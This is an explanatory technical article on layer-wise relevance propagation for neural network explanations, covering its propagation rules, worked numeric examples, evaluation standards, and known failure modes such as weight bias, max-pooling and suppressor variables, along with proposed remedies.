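# Known failure modes of layer-wise relevance propagation and their remedies

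## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute, and what counts as a failure?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual predictions of neural networks. When an image classifier labels a photograph "rooster", LRP gives every pixel a number, its relevance, for how much that pixel counted for or against the label. These numbers can be plotted as colours in a heatmap. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* so that human experts could check the grounds of a classification. LRP works on already trained networks and is fast. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) computed about 204 explanations per second for VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, compared with 2.4 per second for a method that covers up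 one part of the image after another. Researchers have since extended LRP to text classifiers, recurrent networks and transformer language models.

Relevance maps can mislead because the scores can follow large weights, reach extreme values when contributions cancel, stay the same whichever class is being explained, or change when someone rewrites the network without changing its output. Whether these behaviours are faults depends on what the scores should mean, which is not fully settled.

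### Splitting a score into shares

The networks at issue consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron holds a number, its activation. To compute the activation of neuron j, the network multiplies the activation a_i of every neuron i in the layer below by a weight w_ij, then adds up the products together with a constant b_j, the bias:

z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j

A nonlinear function turns z_j into the activation a_j. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each product z_ij = a_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. The last layer of a classifier holds one score per class, called a logit, which another function converts into a probability. LRP normally explains the logit of the predicted class. Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*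 that one can also start from another class to find out which inputs support it.

The output neuron for the chosen class begins with its own logit as relevance, and every other output begins with zero. LRP then works downward. At each step it splits the relevance R_j of neuron j into portions for the neurons that feed j, and the relevance of a lower neuron is the sum of the portions that arrive from above. Bach and colleagues required the portions to add up to R_j. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, down to the inputs:

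f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i

Here f(x) is the logit. This requirement is called conservation. Samek, Montavon and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where whatever flows into a node also flows out.

Conservation alone does not determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. The 2015 paper defines LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas satisfy, and it shows by example that satisfying them is not enough. The example divides a linear classifier's output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. If the contributions are 3 and −2, the output is 1 and the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to the output, but the second share is positive even though that input lowered the score. Shares of 3 and −2 also add up to 1, and they keep the signs. The propagation rule, the formula that divides a neuron's relevance among its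 inputs, determines which division LRP produces.

### The propagation rules

The basic rule, LRP-0, makes the shares proportional to the contributions, positive and negative alike:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

The bias b_j is part of z_j, so it absorbs a portion of the relevance. The inputs of neuron j together receive R_j (1 − b_j / z_j), and relevance is conserved exactly only where the bias is zero.

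Large contributions of opposite sign can leave z_j close to zero, and then the fraction has no upper limit. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of z_j, to keep it away from zero:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The constant absorbs some relevance. Bach and colleagues point out that a very large ε absorbs all of it.

Their other rule, LRP-αβ, stabilises the division without this leak by normalising positive and negative contributions separately. Let z_ij⁺ be the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_ij⁻ the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Then:

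R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) R_j, with α − β = 1

(The 2015 paper has a plus sign between the two terms and requires α + β = 1. The formula is the same with the sign of β reversed.) With α = 1 and β = 0 the second term disappears, and only positive contributions receive relevance. This case is the z⁺-rule:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺) R_j

Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, added a rule that sits between these extremes. LRP-γ keeps negative contributions but gives positive weights extra influence:

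R_i = Σ_j a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺) · R_j

At γ = 0, LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0. As γ grows, it approaches the z⁺-rule if the activations are non-negative, which ReLU guarantees for hidden layers.

The w²-rule dispenses with activations altogether:

R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj²) R_j

Practitioners use the w²-rule for the first layer, where inputs can be any real numbers. The rule can assign relevance to an input of zero because it divides relevance according to the weights alone.

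Most applications use a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. For their rooster image, Samek, Arras and colleagues use LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output and the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers below. Deep Taylor Decomposition, which approximates each neuron around a reference point, provides a theoretical motivation for several of the rules. The attention layers of transformers need their own rules.

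### One network, several maps

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how far the rules diverge. It has no biases:

h1 = ReLU(3x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = 2h1 + h2

For the input (1, 2), h1 = 1 and h2 = 3, so y = 5.

LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z⁺-rule give the same result in the upper layer. Hidden neurons h1 and h2 contribute 2 and 3 to the output, both positive, so they receive relevance 2 and 3. The three rules also agree at h2, where the inputs contribute 1 and 2 and receive relevance 1 and 2.

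The three rules produce different maps because they divide the relevance of h1 differently. At h1, x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes −2. LRP-0 divides each contribution by their sum, which is 1, and multiplies by the relevance of h1, which is 2. This gives 6 to x1 and −4 to x2, and adding the shares from h2 gives the map (7, −2). The z⁺-rule drops the negative contribution and assigns all of h1's relevance to x1, so the map is (3, 2). LRP-γ with γ = 1 doubles the positive weight, so the contributions become 6 and −2, with a sum of 4. The shares from h1 are then 3 and −1, and the map is (4, 1).

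The table adds LRP-ε with ε = 1 and the w²-rule, each in the lower layer only, with LRP-0 above.

| Rule | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3.75 | −0.5 | 3.25 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| z⁺-rule | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| w²-rule | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5 |

Four of the five maps conserve the output exactly but differ on whether x2 contributed for or against it, so conservation alone cannot determine which map to use. Under LRP-γ, the relevance of x2 is 2 − 4/(1 + 3γ), which increases continuously with γ and changes from negative to positive at γ = 1/3. Whether the colour of x2 marks it as evidence for or against the prediction therefore depends partly on a setting that the analyst chose.

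When β is above zero, the LRP-αβ formula is undefined at neuron h2 in this network, because h2 has no negative contributions and the second fraction becomes zero divided by zero. If the software replaces that fraction with zero, h2 passes on α times the relevance it received, and the total relevance is no longer 5.

### Why LRP-0 is gradient × input

One of these maps, gradient × input, can also be derived without a propagation rule, by multiplying each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows how this differs from using the derivative alone, with the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar would earn more in the second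 investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Gradient × input measures these contributions to the total.

In a bias-free ReLU network, LRP-0 and gradient × input produce the same map. To see why, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, R_j = a_j c_j. The factor is 1 at the output. Putting this into LRP-0 gives

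R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) a_j c_j = a_i Σ_j w_ij (a_j / z_j) c_j

The ratio a_j / z_j is 1 when neuron j is active, because then a_j = z_j, and 0 when ReLU sets a_j to zero. The factor for neuron i is therefore c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j, summed over active neurons only. This is the same formula the chain rule gives for derivatives in a ReLU network, so c_i is the derivative of the output with respect to a_i. At the input layer, R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

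In the worked network, both hidden neurons are active at (1, 2), so near that point y = 2(3x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 7x1 − x2. The derivatives are 7 and −1. Multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 gives (7, −2), which matches the LRP-0 map.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues gave an early proof of the equality in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), assuming that the calculation includes the biases and that ε goes to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state it only for networks without biases. The derivation above needs just z_j in the denominator, so the equality also holds with biases if z_j includes them. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses this scaling property to show that gradient × input sums exactly to the output. With biases, however, part of the output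 belongs to them, so the input shares no longer account for all of it.

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε, for negligible ε, always equals the input times a modified derivative, in which the ratio a_j / z_j replaces the slope of the activation function. The ratio equals the slope for ReLU and stays bounded for the hyperbolic tangent. A sigmoid, however, equals 0.5 at zero, so the ratio becomes very large when z_j is near zero, and in their experiments relevance was concentrated on a few inputs.

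*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the ε = 0 case as gradient × input, which has no fraction and so needs no stabiliser. An explicit ε dampens relevance most where the denominator is smallest. In the table's second row, h1, with a sum of 1, loses half of its relevance, while h2, with a sum of 3, loses a quarter. Some analysts want this damping. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) sets ε to 0.1 in every layer of a network for the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic convection, and obtains maps that resemble gradient × input with a smoother spread.

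The equality also means that LRP-0 shares the gradient's defects. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Samek, Montavon and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score fluctuated much faster than the score. For this reason, Samek, Arras and colleagues reserve LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the topmost layers of a network. The rules that favour positive contributions produce smoother maps but depart from the function's own derivatives, as the worked example shows.

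### Standards for judging a map

Samek, Arras and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted mathematical definition of an explanation. Researchers instead use several partial standards, and LRP's critics and defenders have often relied on different ones.

Conservation is the easiest criterion to check, since it only requires comparing the summed relevance with the logit, but it is weak evidence. Sarpong and Commey call it a trivial test for any method that satisfies it by construction, and the table shows four maps from such methods that clearly differ.

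Class sensitivity means that the map changes with the class being explained. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes LRP as producing a separate set of relevance values for each possible target class, with signs that mark evidence for or against that class. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical, they cannot show why the model predicted one class rather than the other. Some resemblance is legitimate, since two classes may depend on the same inputs.

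Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every possible input to have the same relevance maps, even if their layers differ. Gradient × input satisfies this because derivatives depend only on the function a network computes, and LRP-0 satisfies it wherever it coincides with gradient × input. For LRP in general, Sarpong and Commey list the property as conditional on the rule and the architecture.

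The remaining standards involve an experiment. Several of them test faithfulness, which is how well relevance predicts the effect of removing or changing inputs. The simplest experiment yields the leave-one-out score, the change in the output when one removes a single input, usually by setting it to zero:

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0)

In the worked network, removing x1 lowers the output from 5 to 2 and removing x2 raises it to 7, so the leave-one-out scores are (3, −2). LRP-0 matches the score for x2 but gives x1 more than twice its score. The z⁺-rule matches the score for x1 but gives x2 the wrong sign. LRP-γ with γ = 1 matches neither score.

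Occlusion applies the same idea to patches of an image. It measures the network's response directly, but the result depends on the patch size. Ancona and colleagues obtained maps that focused on the main subject of a photograph only when they used the larger patches.

A deletion curve tests how a map ranks the inputs. One removes inputs from most to least relevant and records the output after each removal. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and adds the inputs back in the same order. Both curves depend on what replaces a missing input, and both use only the order of the relevance scores, not their values. All five maps in the table rank x1 first, so they produce the same deletion curve, 5, 2, 0, even though their scores for x2 differ.

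Tests of overlap with a known target compare the map with a region or a set of words marked in advance. The pointing game, for instance, checks whether the most relevant pixel lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Such scores are easy to read but can mislead. If the network recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and miss the box. Sarpong and Commey therefore warn that overlap mixes up agreement with people and agreement with the model. The comparison is safer when the experimenter controls what the network uses, for example by adding a word to the training texts that gives away the label and then verifying that the trained model relies on it.

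### When the standards conflict

In the worked network, no propagation rule can both match the leave-one-out scores and satisfy conservation. Matching the scores requires the map (3, −2), which sums to 1, but conservation requires a sum of 5. The ReLU in h1 causes the conflict. Without x1, the weighted sum there would be −2, but ReLU cuts it to zero, so removing x1 lowers the output by less than the derivative of 7 would suggest.

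Ancona and colleagues generalized this with a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires that for every set of n inputs, the total relevance of the set equals the change in the output when the whole set is removed. For n = 1, this is leave-one-out agreement. When n is the number of all inputs, it is conservation, provided that the output for an empty input is zero. They proved that the methods they compared, including LRP-ε and gradient × input, satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly, since one number per input cannot record how inputs interact.

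To measure the size of the problem, they drew a hundred random sets of n inputs for each of many values of n, correlated the summed attributions with the actual change in the output, and averaged the correlation over a thousand samples per dataset. Leave-one-out scores did best for very small sets and steadily worse as the sets grew. On a shallow classifier of film reviews, which behaved almost linearly, all the methods agreed. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change. The conflict between standards is therefore mild in small, nearly linear models but serious in deep networks, which people most want explained.

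A method can also score well on a test for the wrong reason. When Samek, Montavon and colleagues compared deletion curves, the steepest initial fall came from Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. But after 10% of the pixels were removed, a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog had lost most of its score while looking almost intact. The method had found the pixels to which the network overreacts, and removing them had created an adversarial example, an image altered just enough to fool the classifier. LRP's curve fell steadily until the evidence for the class was gone. Samek and Montavon helped invent LRP, so they are not neutral in preferring the steady curve, but the nearly intact dog is a real objection to treating steepness as a measure of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method ranked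 highest by one faithfulness metric often ranked last by another.

To call a relevance map a failure, we therefore have to specify the standard it fails and what the map is used for. A reader can correctly use the map (3, 2) to find the more important input, but would be wrong to conclude from it that removing x2 would lower the output, because removing x2 would raise it.

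## When does relevance follow large weights and miss inputs that act through many small ones?

One input can drive a neuron through a large weight, and a group of inputs can have the same effect through many small weights. Take a neuron with no bias and 101 inputs, all with activation 1. One input has a weight of 10, and each of the other hundred has a weight of 0.1. The single input contributes 10 and the hundred together contribute 10, so z = 20. Removing either the single input or all of the other hundred lowers z by 10. Because nothing cancels or saturates, every standard from the previous section assigns half of the neuron's relevance to the single input and half to the group.

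The w²-rule, the constant in LRP-ε, max-pooling, and the scaling of the finished map can each distort or hide this division of relevance. All four effects follow arithmetically from the formulas, so the small examples below are derivations, not experimental findings. The later experiments bear on these effects only indirectly, because they test modified rules on image and genome classifiers in which nobody had fixed beforehand how much evidence arrives through weak connections.

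### LRP-0 and the w²-rule

LRP-0 correctly gives the single input 10/20 of the relevance and each of the 100 others 0.1/20, or 0.5%, so the group also gets half. LRP-γ and the z⁺-rule give the same result because every contribution here is positive.

The claim that LRP follows large weights is too broad, because these rules assign relevance based on each input's weight multiplied by its activation. An input with weight 10 and activation 0.01 contributes 0.1, the same as an input with weight 0.1 and activation 1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives two conditions for a feature to receive relevance: the classifier must react to it, and it must be present. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) likewise traces the meaning of the scores to the weighted activations from which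 LRP computes them.

It is true of the w²-rule, which ignores activations. The single input receives

10² / (10² + 100 × 0.1²) = 100/101

or 99% of the relevance, and the hundred share the remaining 1%. The loss grows with the number of pieces. If n inputs match a single input by splitting its weight into n equal parts, the w²-rule gives the whole group 1/(n + 1).

The w²-rule is also sensitive to units. Suppose the single input is a length of 1 metre and is re-entered in centimetres. Its activation becomes 100 and its weight 0.1, so it still contributes 10, and LRP-0 still gives it half the relevance. Under the w²-rule, its share falls from 99% to 1%.

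In the w²-rule's usual place, the first layer, the error does not compound, but that layer produces the final map. Where the inputs have a known range, as pixels do, a rule that takes their values into account is available. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, use it for their last step:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l w_ij⁺ − h w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l w_kj⁺ − h w_kj⁻) · R_j

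Here l and h are the lowest and highest input values. With l = 0 and h = 1, the numerators in the example return to 10 and 0.1, and the group receives half of the relevance again.

### Weak neurons under LRP-ε

Under LRP-ε, a neuron with a positive sum z passes on the fraction z / (z + ε) of its relevance and loses the rest. With ε = 0.25, a neuron with z = 10 passes on 98% of its relevance, while one with z = 0.1 passes on only 29%.

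For example, suppose input A feeds one hidden neuron with activation 10, and input B feeds a hundred hidden neurons with activation 0.1 each. The output is the sum of these activations, 20, half of it due to A and half to B. With LRP-0 in the upper layer and LRP-ε in the lower one, A receives 9.8 and B receives 2.9. B's share of the relevance that reaches the inputs drops from 50% to 23%, and more than a third of the total relevance is lost. The loss grows with depth. If B's signal passed through three such layers of weak neurons, about 2% of its relevance would reach B, while A would keep 93%.

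The fraction of relevance lost to ε depends on the receiving neuron's total z, so within one neuron ε shrinks every input's share by the same factor. In the first example, ε = 5 would cut the single input's share of the neuron's relevance from 50% to 40%, and the combined share of the hundred inputs would fall by the same amount. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes ε as also reducing the flow through weak connections, so that a larger ε leaves relevance only to the stronger ones, but weak connections lose a larger fraction only when they lead to neurons with small sums.

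The obvious remedy is a smaller ε. At ε = 0.001, a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.1 passes on 99% of its relevance. However, a smaller ε gives less protection against the extreme scores it is meant to prevent.

### Max-pooling

Many image and text classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each group. LRP usually gives all of the pool's relevance to the neuron with that activation, as *What is relevant in a text document?* does. Ayyar and colleagues note that gradients behave the same way.

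In a max pool with activations 5.0, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.9, the first neuron receives all the relevance. This matches the forward pass, where the output was that neuron's value, but without that neuron the output would fall only to 4.9. An input that drives only the other three neurons therefore gets no relevance through this pool, even though it could have kept the output at 4.9 by itself.

Proportional pooling divides the relevance in proportion to the activations, which gives the first neuron 25.4% and the others 24.9% each. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each neuron's effect over every order in which the neurons could be added. It gives 26.5% and 24.5%, so proportional pooling is a good approximation for this pool. The approximation is worse when one neuron dominates. With activations 5, 1, 1 and 1, the Shapley value gives the largest neuron 85%, while this remedy gives it 62.5%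 and assigns the rest to neurons that had little to do with the result.

### Small shares that nobody sees

Even when the propagation is right, the reader may miss the group of inputs with small weights, because software usually scales a heatmap to its maximum. Under LRP-0, the single input then appears at full colour and each of the hundred at 1% of it, which looks like zero on most screens. The hundred inputs together carry half of the evidence, but the reader sees only the single input.

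A deletion curve will not reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. LRP-0 and the w²-rule produce the same curve here, although LRP-0 gives the group of small-weight inputs 50% of the relevance and the w²-rule gives it 1%.

The simplest fix is to add up relevance over groups, such as the pixels of a region or the features that describe one property. In the example, the two sums are 50% each. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the map and report positive and negative sums separately, since they can cancel. A large background can also have a large total made up of faint scores. Removing the whole group and measuring the change in the output checks the sum, though the two may disagree in deep networks, as Ancona and colleagues found on Inception V3.

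Summing also cannot restore relevance that propagation has already taken away. The group's total would be 1% under the w²-rule, and input B's hundred neurons would still pass on only 29% of their relevance under LRP-ε.

A cruder remedy is to give every input of a neuron the same share of relevance, whatever its weight or activation. An input that contributes nothing then receives as much as one that contributes 10. In the example, the hundred inputs together receive 99% and the single input receives 1%. This replaces the w²-rule's bias toward the single input with a bias toward the hundred.

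### Rules that reward influence of either sign

Several researchers have redesigned the propagation rule because they found that LRP misjudges how much a neuron matters. Their rules are natural candidates for a remedy, but most were designed to fix a different fault.

Nam and colleagues argued that a strongly active neuron often feeds some neurons through positive weights and others through negative ones. It receives the largest share of the relevance from both groups, but these shares have opposite signs and cancel, so a neuron with great influence ends up with relevance near zero. On a photograph of a dog, a positive-only pass and a negative-only pass highlighted the same parts of the animal. Subtracting one from the other left scattered positive and negative points close together.

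Their method, Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP), ranks neurons by the amount of their influence and disregards its direction. It has three steps:

1. In the layer below the output, RAP computes relevance from the contributions, takes absolute values, and rescales them so that the total stays the same. Scores of 6, −3 and 1 become 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4.
2. In each layer below that, a neuron gives its full relevance R_j to its positive contributors, in proportion to their contributions. It gives its negative contributors an additional amount, R_j · Σ|z_ij⁻| / Σ(|z_ij⁺| + |z_ij⁻|), again in proportion.
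3. The layer now holds too much relevance. RAP subtracts the excess in equal parts from all active neurons, which restores conservation and pushes neurons with little influence below zero.

Negative relevance in a RAP map therefore means "unimportant", whereas in LRP-0 it means "evidence against".

The third step reduces the shares of weak inputs disproportionately. Suppose the 101 inputs are joined by one that contributes −10, so that z = 10, and the neuron holds a relevance of 1. The second step gives 0.5 to the single input, 0.005 to each of the hundred, and 0.33 to the opposing input. The third step then subtracts the excess of 0.33 equally from all 102 inputs, or 0.0033 from each. The single input's share barely changes, but each weak input loses two thirds of its share, and the group's total drops from 0.5 to 0.17.

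Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call this even subtraction arbitrary, and they object to the z⁺-rule inside RAP as well. Their example has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons that the output adds together:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(−5x1 + 6x2)

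Both hidden neurons equal 1. The z⁺-rule sends all the relevance of h1 to x1 and all that of h2 to x2, so the inputs get equal shares, even though the positive contribution behind h2 is three times as large. Relative absolute magnitude LRP keeps the positive contributions but divides them by the absolute value of the neuron's full sum:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij⁺ / (|Σ_k z_kj| + ε) · R_j

The shares become 25% and 75%. With weights of −17 and 18 into h2, they become 10% and 90%. The rule thus gives more relevance to large weights. It also has a problem that the paper that introduced it does not discuss. Removing x1 from the original example raises the output from 2 to 6, yet both rules mark x1 as positive evidence.

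The table compares the rules on the neuron with the opposing input.

| Rule | Single input (+10) | Hundred inputs together (+10) | Opposing input (−10) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| w²-rule | 0.498 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 1 |
| RAP | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Relative absolute magnitude LRP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform shares | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1 |

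Removing either the single input or all hundred small ones would lower the neuron's output from 10 to 0. Removing the opposing input would raise it to 20. Only LRP-0, the oldest rule, matches all three effects, so for a single neuron like this one, the best way to account for many small inputs is to sum their LRP-0 scores. This applies less reliably to whole networks, because LRP-0 has the same noise as the gradient in deep ones.

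### What the redesigned rules achieved in experiments

The tests of RAP mostly measure whether a map highlights the object. Nam and colleagues used VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On ImageNet photographs, they turned each VGG-16 map into an outline and compared it with a hand-drawn one. The overlap (intersection divided by union) was 62% for RAP, 56% for the z⁺-rule and 51% for LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1. They also set pixels with negative relevance to zero, up to 4,000 per image. Accuracy hardly changed for RAP but fell quickly for the other methods that assign negative scores.

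These results support the claim that RAP separates object from background, but they do not show that it divides credit correctly between strong and weak inputs. RAP pushes weak inputs below zero, so it should do well on these tests when the weak inputs are background. The overlap scores also do not reflect a weakness in RAP's first step, which gives the same sign to neurons that lower the score and neurons that raise it. *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (Nam and Lee, 2022) leaves RAP out of its comparison because RAP's maps do not distinguish between classes.

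Vukadin and colleagues judged their rule by a score they devised, which multiplies how consistently a map reflects the most influential pixels by how much of the map falls on the right picture in a mosaic of four. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, the new rule scored 0.272, RAP 0.097 and the z⁺-rule 0.001. The gap between the new rule and the z⁺-rule is less impressive than it looks because the two start from different relevance values. The new rule starts with relevance 1 for the target class and a small negative value for every other class, while the z⁺-rule starts with the target alone and fails the mosaic test. On consistency alone, the new rule scored 0.396 and the z⁺-rule 0.318.

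Contrastive LRP, which also contrasts the target with the other classes, is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.120 on VGG-16 but 0.283 on ResNet-50, where the new rule scored 0.272 and the difference was not statistically significant. Vukadin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 may suffer less from the fault they wanted to correct, but say the reason is unknown. The new denominator therefore seems to help on VGG-16 and to make no clear difference on ResNet-50.

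Attribution Equilibrium comes closer to crediting weak inputs. Nam and Lee first described it as gradient hedging, and the method got its present name in the published version, *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium* (2025). It starts at a late convolutional layer, where it multiplies each activation by the average gradient of its channel, the set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places. It then scales the positive and negative scores to equal totals and multiplies the positive ones by a setting between 1 and 2. On the way down, each layer's relevance is a sum of three portions minus a constant:

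- The first portion divides positive and negative relevance separately, in proportion to activation times absolute weight.
- The second divides the positive relevance again but treats every active neuron as if its activation were 1.
- The third gives negative relevance to inactive neurons, in proportion to absolute weight.

The second portion gives more relevance to weakly active inputs. If one input has an activation of 10 and a hundred have 0.1, all with equal weights, LRP-0 gives the hundred half of the relevance, and this portion gives them 99%. Nam and Lee included it because strongly active neurons at edges and watermarks otherwise draw relevance away from the object. It corrects only for small activations, so when the activations are equal and the weights differ, as in the 101-input example, the split stays at half and half. The method also no longer conserves the output, because the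 setting determines the total relevance rather than the logit.

In the pointing game on VGG-16, with Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, Attribution Equilibrium's most relevant pixel fell on the object 87.8% of the time. Grad-CAM, a coarse method that stops at a late layer, reached 86.6%. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 90.3% against 89.7%. The methods differed more in how much of the image they marked as positive. On VGG-16, Attribution Equilibrium marked 12.5%, while Grad-CAM marked 70%.

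An ablation by Nam and Lee suggests that the portion for weak activations contributes little to pointing-game accuracy. On VGG-16, the first portion alone scored 83.9%. Subtracting the constant raised the score to 87.2%, and adding the other two portions left it unchanged. On the subset of difficult images, those two portions added 1.6 points for VGG-16 and 0.2 for ResNet-50. However, the pointing game checks only one pixel per map, so it is a poor test of whether many weak inputs received the relevance they should have.

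### Concentrating relevance on purpose

Some analysts instead want small scores removed. A genome sequence has no visible object to check a relevance map against, and faint scores all over it may be noise. *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues, 2024) therefore removes the smallest scores in each hidden layer before passing relevance further down.

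The analyst chooses a proportion p of the total relevance to prune. The method sorts a layer's neurons by relevance, treating positive and negative scores separately, and prunes from the bottom until the pruned scores make up that proportion. It then redistributes the pruned relevance among the remaining neurons in one of two ways. PLRP-λ multiplies their scores by a common factor, about 1/(1 − p). PLRP-M sets the activations of the pruned neurons to zero and applies the LRP rule again, which can change the sign of a neuron's relevance. Neither variant prunes the input layer, where pruning would amount to hiding the faint parts of the finished map.

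If the hundred weak inputs of the first example were hidden neurons with slightly different scores, pruning with p = 0.2 would remove about forty of them. After rescaling, the single neuron would hold 62.5% of the relevance and the remaining sixty would hold 37.5%. At p = 0.5 the single neuron would hold all of it. Pruning therefore deliberately concentrates relevance on the single neuron, an effect the w²-rule has unintentionally, and p controls how much.

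Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested values of p from 0 to 0.95 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The maps became much more concentrated even below p = 0.2, and a larger share of the relevance fell inside the object's hand-drawn outline. At high p that share shrank again, because pruning began to remove the object itself. PLRP-λ concentrated relevance faster than PLRP-M. It was also more stable than ordinary LRP under small changes to the image, although they measured stability on only ten images.

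Faithfulness declined slightly in most settings, except for PLRP-M with p below 0.3. At p = 0.15, deleting the top-ranked pixels lowered the class score about as fast as with ordinary LRP, and the curves separated only among the less important pixels. This pattern is expected if pruning discards weak but real evidence, but a small gap does not prove that it does, because deletion curves also depend on how pixels are removed.

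For the genome test, Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues trained networks with 4 or 32 filters on synthetic 250-letter DNA sequences containing known patterns, called motifs. More pruning generally put more of the relevance on the motifs. With PLRP-λ at p = 0.25, some motif letters kept their relevance even though they had scored lower than noise elsewhere in the unpruned map. Thresholding that map would have removed those letters before the noise, so it cannot reproduce this effect of pruning inside the network.

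The motifs occupy known, compact stretches of the sequence, which favours any method that concentrates relevance. If a trait depends on small effects at hundreds of positions, the same pruning could remove the signal along with the noise, and the cleaner map would not show the loss. An analyst who does not know which case applies can compute the map with and without pruning, then delete the pruned inputs as a group and check whether the model's output changes.

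## Why do inputs that carry no information about the answer receive relevance?

Inputs unrelated to the answer can get some of the highest scores in a map, because networks use them to cancel noise in other inputs. Pruning faint scores therefore does not always remove these inputs from the map.

Suppose a sensor measures a signal s, but interference d distorts the reading, so x1 = s + d. A second sensor picks up only the interference, so x2 = d. A linear model can recover the signal exactly by subtracting one reading from the other:

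y = x1 − x2 = s

If the signal s is 1 and the interference d is 5, the readings are x1 = 6 and x2 = 5, the output is 1, and LRP-0 assigns relevance 6 to x1 and −5 to x2. But if s and d are independent, x2 alone carries no information about s.

The interference d is a distractor. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, an input that is not associated with the target by itself but improves predictions by helping the model remove noise from another input. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this as collider bias, where x2 becomes informative in combination with x1 because both s and d influence x1. Knowing only that x1 = 6 leaves s uncertain, but also knowing that x2 = 5 gives s = 1.

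*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease whose frequency varies with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees relevance assigned to age could wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor.

### How the distractor enters the map

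Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, used the two-sensor example to argue that LRP gives the wrong explanation even for a linear model, the simplest kind of neural network. They split the input into a signal part, (s, 0), and a distractor part, (d, d). LRP-0 multiplies each input by its weight, so its map contains both parts:

(6, −5) = (1, 0) + (5, −5)

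In the forward pass, the model adds the two distractor terms and they cancel. LRP-0 leaves them side by side. Because they sum to zero, the map still conserves the output exactly, so a conservation check does not reveal them. (Haufe and colleagues state that LRP reduces to the weights in a linear model, which would give (1, −1). That is the gradient, not LRP-0, but it also gives x2 a non-zero score.)

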